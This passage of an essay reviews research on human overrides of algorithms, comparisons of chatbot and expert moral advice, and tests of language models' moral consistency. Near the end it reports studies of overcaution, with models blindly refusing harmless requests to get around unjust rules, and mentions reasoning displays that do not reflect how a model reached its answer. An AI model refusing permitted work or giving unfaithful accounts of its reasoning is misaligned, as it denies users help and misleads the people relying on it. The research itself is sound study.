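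Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed statistical methods for dealing with these missing outcomes and applied them to judges in an American city, using records that start in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than rejecting its recommendations at random.

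The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. In any large group some people will do well by chance, but Angelova and colleagues also found that the successful judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm didn't have, and less likely to overreact to dramatic events. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, and it is what one would expect if some judges can tell a broken leg from a vivid detail.

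The policy these results support depends on what a court knows about its judges. If it can't tell which judges belong to the 10%, it will probably get more accurate decisions by discouraging all overrides. If it keeps records of each judge's overrides and their outcomes, it can let the successful judges keep overriding. A judge's confidence is a poor substitute for such records, since many of the other 90% presumably also thought they were improving on the algorithm.

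Public pressure doesn't seem to improve poor overrides. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow algorithmic recommendations to detain high-risk defendants shortly before an election, then soon returned to their usual habits. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so the added deference didn't make bail decisions noticeably more effective.

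One reason may be that a recommendation protects a judge from blame as well as providing information. In Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to recommendations changing the consequences judges face for certain decisions. A judge who releases a defendant against advice may expect more blame if the defendant reoffends than a judge who followed advice to release, even if both had the same evidence.

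### Screeners who received wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers test whether people notice when a tool is wrong. Call screeners there decide whether the authorities should investigate reports of child mistreatment. A program gives them a score for the family's risk, but for a time it calculated some scores from faulty data.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares what screeners did when the displayed score was right and when it was wrong. The screeners changed their decisions after they began using the program, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score that misstated the risk, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

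The screeners had heard the caller's allegations and could look at the family's records, so if the faulty data left out something important, they could notice that the score didn't fit what they knew.

De-Arteaga and colleagues take their results as a warning against full automation. This is fair, since no automatic system would have caught a fault nobody knew about. But the finding doesn't show that overrides made the screeners' decisions more accurate overall. In a simplified example with 1,000 recommendations, 900 are right, and screeners reject 40% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. They correct 40 mistakes but spoil 180 right answers, even though they are twice as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. If a fault makes half of the recommendations wrong, the same screeners correct 200 mistakes and spoil 100 right answers. So screeners may be a useful protection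 against faults even if they can't improve on the tool when it is working normally.

### People working with AI systems

The same question arises when a person works with an AI system. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from papers published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, did better alone.

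Whether people and an AI system did better together than either did alone depended partly on which was more accurate to begin with. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the system 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the system 73%, and the two together 69%. The people who were good at recognising birds could probably also tell when the system had misidentified one. The people judging hotel reviews were barely better than chance, so they had little basis for overruling the system.

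*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment, closely resembling the running example, in which professional radiologists read chest X-rays. Predictions from an AI program didn't improve their diagnoses on average, but information about the patient's history did. The radiologists gave the program's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and treated the two as independent although both came from the same image. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists stopped making these mistakes, it would usually be better to give each case either to a radiologist or to the program than to have a radiologist work with the program.

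Trials with chatbots gave a similar result at first. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo, Hom and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those who could use only their normal reference sources scored 74%. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

Later trials found larger benefits for doctors. In a 2025 trial by many of the same researchers, *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks*, 92 doctors made decisions about treatment and other care. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, built a system in which the doctor and the AI model each diagnosed a case, and the model then described where they agreed and disagreed.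 The 70 clinicians scored 75% with their usual resources. With the system, they scored 85% if the model answered first and 82% if they did. The model alone scored 90%, but the trial was too small to show whether it was better than the doctors using it.

In these trials, doctors gained from using the model, but nobody has shown that the model's answers improved when a doctor could overrule them. This is partly because the doctor and the model read the same written case, so the doctor couldn't notice that a patient was limping or that his wife had answered all the questions. Such trials leave out the information that would make an override worthwhile. They show that doctors add little when they have no extra information, but real consultations may be different.

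Doctors can also follow a model too readily. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan a chatbot's advice on six written cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others. Unlike the child-welfare screeners, who caught some wrong scores because they had other information to compare them with, these doctors had only the written case and the advice.

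Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast-cancer screening with or without an AI system, tested an alternative to having people check every answer. The system sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, whereas two radiologists normally read every image. Screening with the system detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% under the normal arrangement, with the same rate of false alarms, according to results published in *The Lancet* in 2026. The trial shows that people and a program can work well together when people use the program to help decide where to spend their time. It doesn't show how much the radiologists added, because it had no group in which the system worked alone.

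### When overrides help

The best-supported sign of a good override is private information, meaning information the source doesn't have. It helped the successful bail judges, and patient histories helped the radiologists. Re-examining evidence that the source has already used well is much less likely to help. Before overriding a source, a person can therefore ask what information she has that the source lacks, and whether it would change the source's answer.

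But private information helps only if it predicts the outcome. The hiring managers had met the applicants and still seem to have chosen worse. A manager may learn from an interview that an applicant is charming, which the test didn't measure, but charm may be a poor predictor of whether he will stay. Without feedback, she may never learn which information is predictive.

There is less direct evidence for feedback. Bishop and Trout plausibly explain how a lack of it keeps people overconfident, but none of the field studies gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others. The X-ray case would be a good place to try it, because biopsies can show who was right whichever way the junior doctor decides. If the hospital logged her overrides, she might find after a year that she had been right about 18 of 20 patients with old scans but only 20 of the 80 for whom she relied on a hunch. In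 bail cases, a court gets feedback only about the people it releases, so a judge who wrongly detains people could go on doing so for years without finding out.

Most of the evidence counts against frequent overrides. Managers who made more exceptions had worse results, and people in the experiments saw exceptions too often. But overriding rarely doesn't guarantee overriding well. Someone who overrides a good source twice a year on a whim will do little damage, but no good. And when a source is failing badly, frequent overrides are the right response. The sensible number of overrides depends on how many mistakes the source makes and how many of them a person can recognise.

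### What accuracy scores leave out

All of these studies compare judgment with rules by counting good and bad outcomes. That is the right test when the question is whether a defendant will appear in court, but it can't show whether judgment matters apart from accuracy. The housing judge and the book that always matches her verdicts would get the same score.

The scores can also count a reasonable decision as a mistake. Suppose a defendant has a 30% chance of missing his court date, and a judge releases him because he is the only person looking after his two children. If he misses the date, his release counts as a failed override. But the judge may have agreed with the algorithm about the risk and thought that keeping the family together was worth it. Researchers can add more outcomes, as Angelova and her colleagues did with fairness, but someone still has to decide how much a missed court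 date matters compared with two children in care, which a record of kept court dates can't determine.

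## Machine answers rated against those of human experts

Moral advice can't be checked independently the way a diagnosis can be checked with a biopsy, so researchers who compare chatbots with human advisers have mostly asked people which advice they prefer. In several of these studies, people liked the chatbot's advice as much as a professional ethicist's or slightly more.

It takes four claims to get from such a result to the conclusion that people should defer to a chatbot on moral questions:

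- People rate its advice above an expert's.
- Its advice is better than the expert's.
- Its advice will also be better in new cases.
- People should adopt its answers because it gave them.

### A columnist and a chatbot

Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, answers readers' moral questions in a New York Times column called The Ethicist. Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer 20 questions from the column. All 20 appeared after OpenAI finished training that version of the model, so it couldn't have memorised Appiah's replies. The researchers gave it one of his other answers as a sample of his style and adjusted their instructions until its answers resembled his in length and layout. His answers averaged 343 words and GPT-4's averaged 323.

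Three groups of people judged the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Some scored the usefulness of single answers from 1 to 7. Others saw both answers to a question and chose the more useful one.

| Judges | Appiah's average score | GPT-4's average score | Choices favouring GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people recruited online | 5.05 | 5.06 | 311 of 517 (60%) |
| 90 MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 135 of 263 (51%) |
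| 18 academics and clergy | 4.94 | 4.92 | 61 of 110 (55%) |

Only the online group had a statistically significant preference. Only about a dozen of the academics and clergy made direct choices, too few to show that they found the two sets of answers equally good. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) gives a confidence interval for this group's preference so wide that such experts might prefer Appiah about two times in three, or GPT-4 three times in four.

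The usefulness scores are more informative. Across the three groups, GPT-4 scored an estimated 0.11 points higher than Appiah, a tiny difference of 0.08 standard deviations. The data make it unlikely that Appiah had an advantage of more than about a quarter of a point.

The 2026 paper also reports a new experiment with 642 people recruited online, using GPT-4 and the same 20 questions. One group saw only the questions and said 27% of the time that they would rather have advice from ChatGPT than from a human expert. A second group read both answers, labeled by source, and chose GPT-4's 47% of the time. A third group read the same answers without labels and chose GPT-4's 54% of the time.

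The chatbot's lead among people who didn't know the source was therefore smaller than in 2023, and the third group's usefulness scores for the two sources didn't differ significantly. The labels alone lowered GPT-4's figure by about seven percentage points. The larger rise, from 27% to 47%, is harder to interpret because, as the researchers acknowledge, they asked the first group whom they would rather hear from and the second which answer was more useful.

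On four of the questions, people favoured the chatbot *less* after reading its advice. One was about beachgoers who claim a spot with their belongings and then leave. On these questions, Appiah gave clear instructions while GPT-4 was more abstract.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison, in which 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from Appiah and from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, people rated the chatbot's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. The psychologist Maximilian Maier describes the differences as slight in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. Meincke and colleagues add that OpenAI may have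 trained GPT-4o on material from the period when some of Appiah's columns appeared.

Both models are now several generations old. A current model might outscore the experts by more, but its lead would still be only in ratings.

### What the ratings measure

Terwiesch and Meincke used ratings because most ethical dilemmas, they argue, have no single best solution, so we should judge advice by how useful it seems to the person facing the dilemma. They couldn't contact the anonymous letter writers, so they asked other people to imagine being in their place.

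This is sensible, but a dilemma with several acceptable answers can also have unacceptable ones, and people may find an answer useful because it permits what they already wanted to do. The 2026 paper nevertheless proposes that the debate move on from whether AI can give expert-quality ethical advice to whether people will trust it. That would be premature, because the ratings show only that the advice seemed as good as an expert's.

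Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objects to relying on crowds of online raters. He points out in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that someone reading quickly might struggle to accept an answer Appiah had thought about at length. He thinks it is wrong to assume that such readers' average verdict is more reliable than Appiah's own.

The timings in the Wharton study support him. Online participants who compared answers spent a median of 29 minutes on about ten dilemmas, or less than three minutes on each. Just reading a 150-word letter and both replies once would take more than three minutes at 240 words a minute.

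A hurried reader might miss that one of the main reasons GPT-4 gave in one reply didn't fit the facts. A man wrote that he had a secret trust fund paying him $25,000 a month, and asked whether he should tell his spouse, a hard-working doctor. GPT-4 objected that the spouse could have chosen whether to work so hard, "knowing there was a safety net". But the man's letter said that he had repeatedly assured his spouse that they didn't need to work because his income was secure, so the spouse already knew about the safety net, though not where the money came from. GPT-4's general advice to be honest may still have been right.

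Marcus's objection applies less to the academics and clergy, who received $250 each and took nearly four minutes per dilemma when they compared answers. They didn't clearly favour Appiah either. This result is the study's best evidence that GPT-4's advice was good, but it comes from a few people whom the researchers found mainly through their own contacts.

#### Style and persuasion

Length can't explain GPT-4's result in the Wharton study, because the researchers matched the length of the answers, but length or style may have affected other comparisons. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral judgments higher than those of university undergraduates. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to wording. GPT-4o likewise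 used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which The Decoder reports may partly explain its higher ratings. Lazar, whose laboratory has run similar comparisons, also thinks that length and style often sway people's choices.

Suppose two radiologists write to patients about their X-rays. One is right 90% of the time and writes curt letters, while the other is right 80% of the time and writes kind, clear ones. Patients might easily prefer the second radiologist's letters 60% of the time. A hospital could discover from biopsies that patients were choosing the less accurate radiologist, but nobody has a comparable test for moral advice.

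Recent AI systems are also very good at persuading people. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI outdid champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. Skill at fundraising doesn't depend on whether the charity is a good one. Terwiesch himself told Scientific American that someone skilled at persuasion can also persuade us that their ethical advice is good.

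People's preference for a chatbot's advice is weak evidence of its quality if the chatbot could have persuaded them equally well with worse advice. A persuasive answer isn't necessarily a bad one, since good arguments also persuade people. Researchers could learn more by having one writer restate both advisers' recommendations in the same style.

Displayed reasoning creates a similar problem. Many chatbots show users reasoning steps, or a summary of them, before answering. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites evidence that these steps don't always reflect how the model reached its answer, and that an apparent explanation can increase people's trust even when its content is random. So raters may reward a chatbot for explaining itself even if the explanation is poor.

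Rating single answers also can't reveal some kinds of error. Maier and his colleagues found that language models have a stronger preference than people for doing nothing over acting, called "omission bias". The models also had a bias between "yes" and "no" that people didn't show. A rater can't notice either bias from one answer to one version of a question.

### Using philosophers' criteria

One way to reduce these problems is to ask about particular parts of moral reasoning. In *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026), people and six language models analysed moral scenarios in five parts: identifying the morally relevant features, weighing them, explaining why they mattered, reaching a conclusion, and saying what further information would help. Online raters then compared pairs of analyses without knowing their sources.

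The first experiment used 12 scenarios adapted from published research. Every model did at least as well as ordinary people on every part. The results imply that GPT-4o would identify relevant features better than a layperson about 58% of the time, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would do so about 53% of the time.

For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 scenarios from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded language and added irrelevant facts around the important ones. Claude's figure fell to about 41%. Claude and two other models did worse than ordinary people at identifying what mattered, while GPT-4o and the other two did about as well as people. Part of the models' earlier success may therefore have come from scenarios that were in their training data or in which somebody had already picked out the relevant facts.

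Twelve professional philosophers also wrote analyses for the second experiment, and the raters judged these no better than the laypeople's. Kilov and colleagues suggest that the laypeople reasoned about as well as the philosophers. But perhaps the raters, who were laypeople themselves, couldn't recognise what the philosophers did better. If so, they also couldn't tell whether a model was reasoning at a philosopher's level. The researchers chose the best human response to each scenario, which could also have hidden a difference between the average philosopher and the average layperson.

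The raters agreed slightly more often than they would have by chance. On average, 73% of them chose the more popular analysis in a pair. If eight people chose by tossing coins, the more popular choice would get 64% of the votes on average.

#### Marking against a list

*MoReBench* (2025) uses marking criteria instead of preferences. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy, most of them with doctorates, wrote a list of criteria, or rubric, for each of 1,000 scenarios. In one scenario, a man must decide whether to force himself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked out of kindness. Each rubric has at least 20 criteria, weighted from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for something essential, and another expert reviewed it. A language model then marks other models' reasoning against the rubric.

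The models avoided harmful or illegal recommendations about 80% of the time, but met fewer than half of the criteria for integrating conflicting considerations. Their scores barely correlated with their positions on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences.

This is further evidence against treating popularity as a sign of good moral reasoning, though it isn't decisive. Chatbot Arena covers all kinds of requests, and the comparison used only a few models. The main results also concern the notes models produce before answering, whereas users judge the answers.

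Length still affects scores under a rubric, because a longer analysis has more chances to satisfy a criterion. *MoReBench* therefore also reports a corrected score, which is the original multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average number of characters. A model that scores 60 with 2,000 characters drops to 30, below a model that scores 45 with 1,000. This correction penalises careful explanation as much as padding.

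Lazar objects that the best models' scores, which he puts at about 60% to 70%, are hard to interpret without knowing how people would do on the same task. *MoReBench* partly answers this objection with analyses of about 500 words that experts wrote for 30 of the scenarios. The ones intended to be high-quality averaged only 0.53 out of 1. Humans writing a short essay evidently miss many of the criteria too, so the models' scores don't show that the models reason worse than experts.

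*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), a later study by Lazar and collaborators, had models write the rubrics, as the philosophers had done. On 100 scenarios, rubrics by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured between 83.6% and 89.0% of the content of the philosophers' rubrics. Smaller models captured 81% to 86%, although their open-ended answers had scored only 53% to 58% against the same human rubrics. These smaller models could apparently identify many considerations that they left out when simply asked for an analysis. Lazar concludes that moral reasoning about a single written case is "either solved or solvable".

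The study makes the earlier scores look less damning, but it leaves two doubts. A model can capture more of a philosopher's criteria by listing more of its own. If a philosopher writes 20 criteria, a model could capture 18 of them by writing 60, including many that don't matter. According to the study, moral reasoning isn't a matter of listing as many considerations as possible. Lazar reports that the models' criteria were less ambiguous than the philosophers', which is to their credit, but a clear criterion can still be irrelevant.

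The other doubt is whether a high score on a rubric shows that an answer is right. *MoReBench* had a second group of experts write good analyses that reached the opposite conclusions from the first group's, and these scored 0.55, about the same as the first group's 0.53. The researchers wanted this result because they didn't want to favour one side of a dilemma. But two advisers could then both get excellent marks while one tells a woman to report her brother to the police and the other tells her not to. The marks would give her reason to read both analyses carefully, but not to adopt one adviser's answer over the other's.

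### From newspaper letters to new cases

Even if GPT-4's advice on the 20 letters was as good as Appiah's, the letters represent a narrow range of requests for advice. The letter writers had already decided that they faced a moral problem and selected the facts they thought relevant. Most people asking a chatbot for help with a work email haven't done either. Terwiesch and Meincke are careful to limit their claim to 20 pieces of written advice by one columnist.

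Matching one columnist is also a limited achievement in a field where experts disagree. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on a set of cases. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it approximated what its trainer would advise. A model that writes like Appiah may have a similar problem. If another philosopher would have answered half of the letters differently, matching Appiah doesn't show which of the two to follow.

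Lazar describes a follow-up to *Discerning What Matters* in which his team made 1,000 generated scenarios harder by adding distractions such as irrelevant details and surrounding conversations. The models picked out much the same features with or without the distractions. This suggests that the earlier weakness was temporary, or that 12 scenarios were too few to measure it. But the test mainly measures whether distractions change a model's answers, so a model that overlooked the same important fact both times would also pass.

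Another study by his team found a weakness that newspaper dilemmas would probably not reveal. The researchers asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without authority, in cases where helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's models refused these requests nearly as often as they refused requests that deserved refusal. xAI's Grok made the opposite mistake, helping with many harmful requests as well, while Claude and Gemini were better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

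So someone who got excellent advice from an OpenAI model about telling a spouse a secret might still get poor advice about an unfair landlord. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* calls it a "fallacy of composition" to infer broad competence from success at a narrow task. As with the X-ray program, the remedy is to test the model on the kind of case in question. Whether its verdicts are consistent across cases is a separate question.

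### Diagnoses and forecasts

Medicine and forecasting allow a more direct comparison, because the right answer can eventually be known. For *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. A doctor or an AI system got a short description of the patient, asked questions, ordered tests and gave a diagnosis. Another AI model then compared that diagnosis with the one in the journal.

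Microsoft's system, which ran on OpenAI's 2025 model o3, diagnosed about 80% of cases correctly. The 21 experienced doctors in the study averaged 20%. A preference for a warm or confident style could not have produced this gap, because a wrong diagnosis would be scored as wrong however well it was written.

The study gives strong evidence that the system was better than the doctors on these cases under these conditions, but much weaker evidence about ordinary clinic work, so the result doesn't mean that the system is four times as good as a doctor. The cases were unusually hard, the doctors were generalists, and the researchers didn't let them look anything up or consult colleagues. A doctor who sees mostly coughs and sore backs also needs to know when a patient has nothing serious, which a set of remarkable illnesses can't test.

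Forecasting contests can avoid the problem of memorised answers, since nobody knows the answers yet. In the summer of 2025, the forecasting website Metaculus ran a contest with about 60 questions on topics such as politics and the economy. Contestants gave probabilities, and scored well if they gave a high probability to what then happened, especially when others had given it a low one. An AI system from the British company Mantic came eighth out of more than 500 entrants.

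Eighth place over 60 questions could be partly luck, and the contest wasn't limited to professional forecasters. But an 80% forecast earns the same points however well the forecaster argues for it. Repeating the contest every season also builds a record on new questions, which the journal cases can't do. That record helps support the claim that a system is reliable, as well as the claim that it did well once.

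Researchers could use part of this method to test moral advice, because many moral decisions depend on predictions, such as whether an elderly father will be lonelier in a nursing home. They could ask Appiah and a chatbot to make such predictions, then check them a year later. This would test whether an adviser knows what is likely to happen, but not whether the adviser knows how much the father's loneliness should count against his daughter's exhaustion.

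### Deferring to a reliable moral adviser

Even if researchers somehow showed that a chatbot was more reliable than most people on moral questions, philosophers would still disagree about whether people should defer to it.

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, Alison Hills (2009) argues against deferring to others. In one of her examples, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat. A reliable friend tells her that it is wrong, and Eleanor believes her without further thought. Hills allows that Eleanor may now *know* that eating meat is wrong, but denies that she *understands* why. Hills takes understanding to be a set of abilities, so Eleanor would have to be able to explain the reasons in her own words and draw the right conclusions about similar cases. But she can't work out whether it would also be wrong to eat mussels, or meat grown in a laboratory.

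Hills thinks this matters because morality requires more than correct answers. We should also do the right thing for the right reasons and be able to justify ourselves to others. If Eleanor refuses her mother's roast lamb, the only justification she can give is that her friend told her to.

This argument counts against deferring but not against asking for advice. Hills doesn't object to listening to another person's reasons and assessing them for oneself. A chatbot can supply reasons at any hour, so it could do more than her friend did to help Eleanor understand, but she would have to do some of the thinking. *Limitations of Computational Morality* cites Sven Nyholm's warning that it is easier to use AI to act *as if* one had some special intelligence than to become more intelligent oneself. Eleanor could test her understanding by asking the chatbot for a slightly different case and working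 out her own answer before reading the chatbot's.

David Enoch (2014) replies to such worries in *A Defense of Moral Deference*. He imagines having to decide whether to support a war when a friend's moral judgment about wars is more reliable than his own. If he follows his own judgment, he runs a greater risk of supporting an unjust war, which would harm other people. Enoch argues that we owe it to those people to reduce the risk of wronging them, and that insisting on working out the answer ourselves would therefore be self-indulgent.

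Suppose the manager of a care home makes 100 difficult decisions a year, each affecting a different resident. She would get 70 right on her own and 85 by following an adviser. If she refuses to defer, 15 more residents will be wronged so that she can exercise her own understanding. Hills is right that the manager loses something by deferring, but it is hard to see why residents should be wronged to spare her that loss. Hills's argument seems stronger when there is time to think, or when the person deciding will bear most of the consequences.

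Enoch's argument depends on the manager knowing that the adviser is more reliable. If all she knows is that online raters preferred its advice 60% of the time, following it might protect 15 residents or harm 15 others. She could reasonably consult it and still look for other opinions. Sokol (2025), a medical ethicist, gives doctors similar advice in *Meet your new medical ethicist*. He considers ChatGPT a credible ethics adviser but recommends a second, human opinion on important matters.

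The manager also needs some understanding to defer well. Suppose she asks a chatbot whether staff may lock the bedroom door of a resident who wanders at night. She mentions his falls and the shortage of staff, but not that he spent three years in a prison camp, because it doesn't occur to her that this matters. Even a very reliable adviser might then give her the wrong answer, unless it asked about his past.

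## Whether language models judge consistently across cases and over time

Suppose the care-home manager asks a chatbot on Monday whether staff may lock a resident's door at night, and the chatbot advises against it. On Thursday she asks about another resident who wanders, and it advises her to lock the door. Either answer might look sensible by itself. Before following both, she needs to know what made the two cases different and how the chatbot would treat a third resident.

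Lazar calls reasoning well about a single case "local" moral competence, and reasoning that holds together over many cases "global" competence. He divides global competence into three parts:

- Consistency means giving the same answer to the same question. If the manager sends Monday's message again, she should get Monday's advice.
- Robustness means giving the same answer after a change that doesn't matter morally. The advice shouldn't depend on whether she mentions the weather.
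- Coherence means that answers to relevantly different questions make sense together. If Monday's resident should have an unlocked door because of the danger of fire, so should Thursday's, unless something outweighs that danger.

Lazar thinks coherence matters most. Language models can easily justify either side of a question, so users can infer little about the next case from a good justification in this one. If a model's verdicts also have to fit together, users can start to predict what it will do from its justifications. Lazar borrows John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which a person keeps adjusting their judgments to one another until they fit. A model that detected a conflict between Monday's advice and Thursday's could change either, because Lazar doesn't want earlier verdicts to bind a model as precedents bind a court.

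He considers the objection that people are rarely coherent themselves. He replies that institutions and other people help to keep human behaviour in line, and that human limits needn't set the standard for machines. This is a fair reply for someone designing a model. But the manager is choosing between a chatbot and a colleague, so the comparison with people matters to her, and few of the tests include one.

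### Asking again in different words

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same message can get different answers. If the manager sent Monday's message 20 times, she might get 14 replies against locking the door and six in favour. At that rate, someone who asked only once would get the minority advice 30% of the time. Lazar wonders whether the model's true answer is a single reply or the overall result of many. He expects the combined answers to become fairly coherent while single replies still vary.

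*Language Model Moral Competence*, a literature review by Lazar's laboratory, MINT, describes several older tests. In one, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had seven models judge more than 10,000 personal conflicts from Reddit. GPT-4's agreement with itself was 0.85 and Llama 2's was 0.37, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Models are less consistent when a question is reworded. Yuan and colleagues (2024) used 1,730 dilemmas in which both options were defensible. According to MINT, even leading models of the time gave the same verdict on differently worded versions only 60% to 80% of the time. A coin toss would give the same verdict on two versions half the time. Neither verdict was necessarily wrong, but the wording sometimes determined which one a user got.

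Nunes and colleagues (2024) examined one kind of coherence in both people and language models by comparing the general values they endorsed with their verdicts on concrete cases. Stated values accounted for 17% to 38% of the variation in people's verdicts, compared with 1% to 10% for GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. By this measure, people were more coherent than these two models, which are now old, but still not very coherent.

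### Whether distracting text hides what matters

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested robustness on 1,000 cases, following the same group's study of 12 scenarios. The cases cover concerns such as harm, fairness and loyalty, in settings from close relationships to the treatment of outsiders. Eight models from early 2026 listed the morally relevant features of each case, both in a clean version and in versions with an unrelated story, irrelevant details or an unrelated earlier chat added as noise.

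The researchers used a program that converts text into numbers to measure how close two lists were in meaning, with 1 as the highest score, so nobody had to decide whether a list was right. A model's noisy and clean lists had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86. Its lists for unrelated cases averaged 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model. As a check, they also tested a much weaker model, and in several conditions its scores fell to about the level of unrelated cases.

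Noise often changed how many features a model listed. Kilov and colleagues interpret this as a change of format, but acknowledge that their measure may be too coarse to detect a moral change. A simple calculation supports their caution. Suppose a model lists ten features of the care-home case, but with noise added it leaves out one, the resident's three years in a prison camp. The researchers matched each feature with the closest one in the other list and averaged the similarity scores. If nine features score 0.85 and the missing one scores 0.61, the average is still about 0.83. The model would appear robust even though it had omitted the fact that might decide the case.

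It would help to compare these scores with how similar a model's lists are when it reads the same clean case twice. If that similarity were 0.87, the noise would have had almost no effect, but at 0.97 it would have had a noticeable effect.

Stable lists don't guarantee stable verdicts either. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short stories or pictures before moral questions, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Unpleasant stories, such as one about a foul smell, generally made models less likely to choose the action that follows ordinary moral rules. In clear-cut cases, the drop averaged more than 30 percentage points for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. GPT-4.1, the only large commercial model they tested, was steadier, and its judgments of other people's behaviour didn't shift by a statistically significant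 amount.

Kilov and colleagues used some of the same stories, but they tested different models and measured different things, so the two studies need not conflict. A model could list the victim's injuries in both versions and still give them less weight after a story about a bad smell. Researchers could test whether newer models avoid this by giving them Shaw and colleagues' questions.

People may be distractible too. Shaw and colleagues cite psychology experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. Critics dispute whether such experiments are sound. The experiments also used different distractions and tasks from those used with the models, so they can't show whether people would do better than the models on these questions.

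### Whether models see when a rule fails

A robust adviser must respond to the relevant features of a case and ignore the rest. Aristotle's judge knows that a sound general rule can fail in a particular case, and some rules aren't sound to begin with. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models take these possibilities into account when users ask for help getting around rules. OpenAI's models and Grok did badly on these requests.

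A language model wrote the 1,290 requests. In the control cases, the rule was just and properly applied, so a good adviser would refuse. In the other cases, something undermined the rule:

- The body that imposed it had no authority to do so.
- The rule was indefensible in itself, for example because it was arbitrary or obsolete.
- Someone was applying it unfairly, for example by enforcing it retroactively.
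- The user had a compelling reason to make an exception.

One request came from a journalist under authoritarian censorship. The researchers tried to include only cases where a moderate, impartial person would see the problem immediately.

Across 18 model configurations from seven families, the models refused 75.4% of the requests about undermined rules. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it offered sympathy or general information but left the user unable to do what they had asked about. The models helped with the other 24.6%, compared with 4.2% of the control requests. So they distinguished between the two kinds of rule but usually refused requests about either.

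Some of these refusals may have had a good reason. Lazar describes the requests as harmless, but an automated check flagged 57% of those about undermined rules as needing information that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to get past a security system. The check may have flagged too many requests. The models still refused 59.6% of the requests it didn't flag.

The GPT-5.4 models helped with only 8% to 11% of the requests about undermined rules. Grok-4 helped with 58% of them, but also with 33.5% of the control requests, where the rule was sound. It was therefore only 1.7 times as likely to help when the rule was undermined, compared with about six times for all the models together. Help from Grok-4 is thus very weak evidence that a rule deserved to be broken.

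In 57.5% of the cases with undermined rules, the models discussed whether the rule deserved compliance, according to a language model that marked the replies, though human reviewers found that this marker gave credit too readily. Pattison and colleagues conclude that models often recognise the problem with a rule and refuse anyway, which would mean that their behaviour is inconsistent with their judgment. But the marker also gave credit when a model considered the problem and decided that the rule should stand, so some of the refusals may have followed from the model's reasoning.

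A human baseline would also be useful here. Many lawyers or union officials might refuse to help someone break a rule they consider unjust, because they fear the consequences or think a formal complaint is better. Lazar would like to know how many of the requests would get helpful answers on online forums.

### Whether preferences follow reasons

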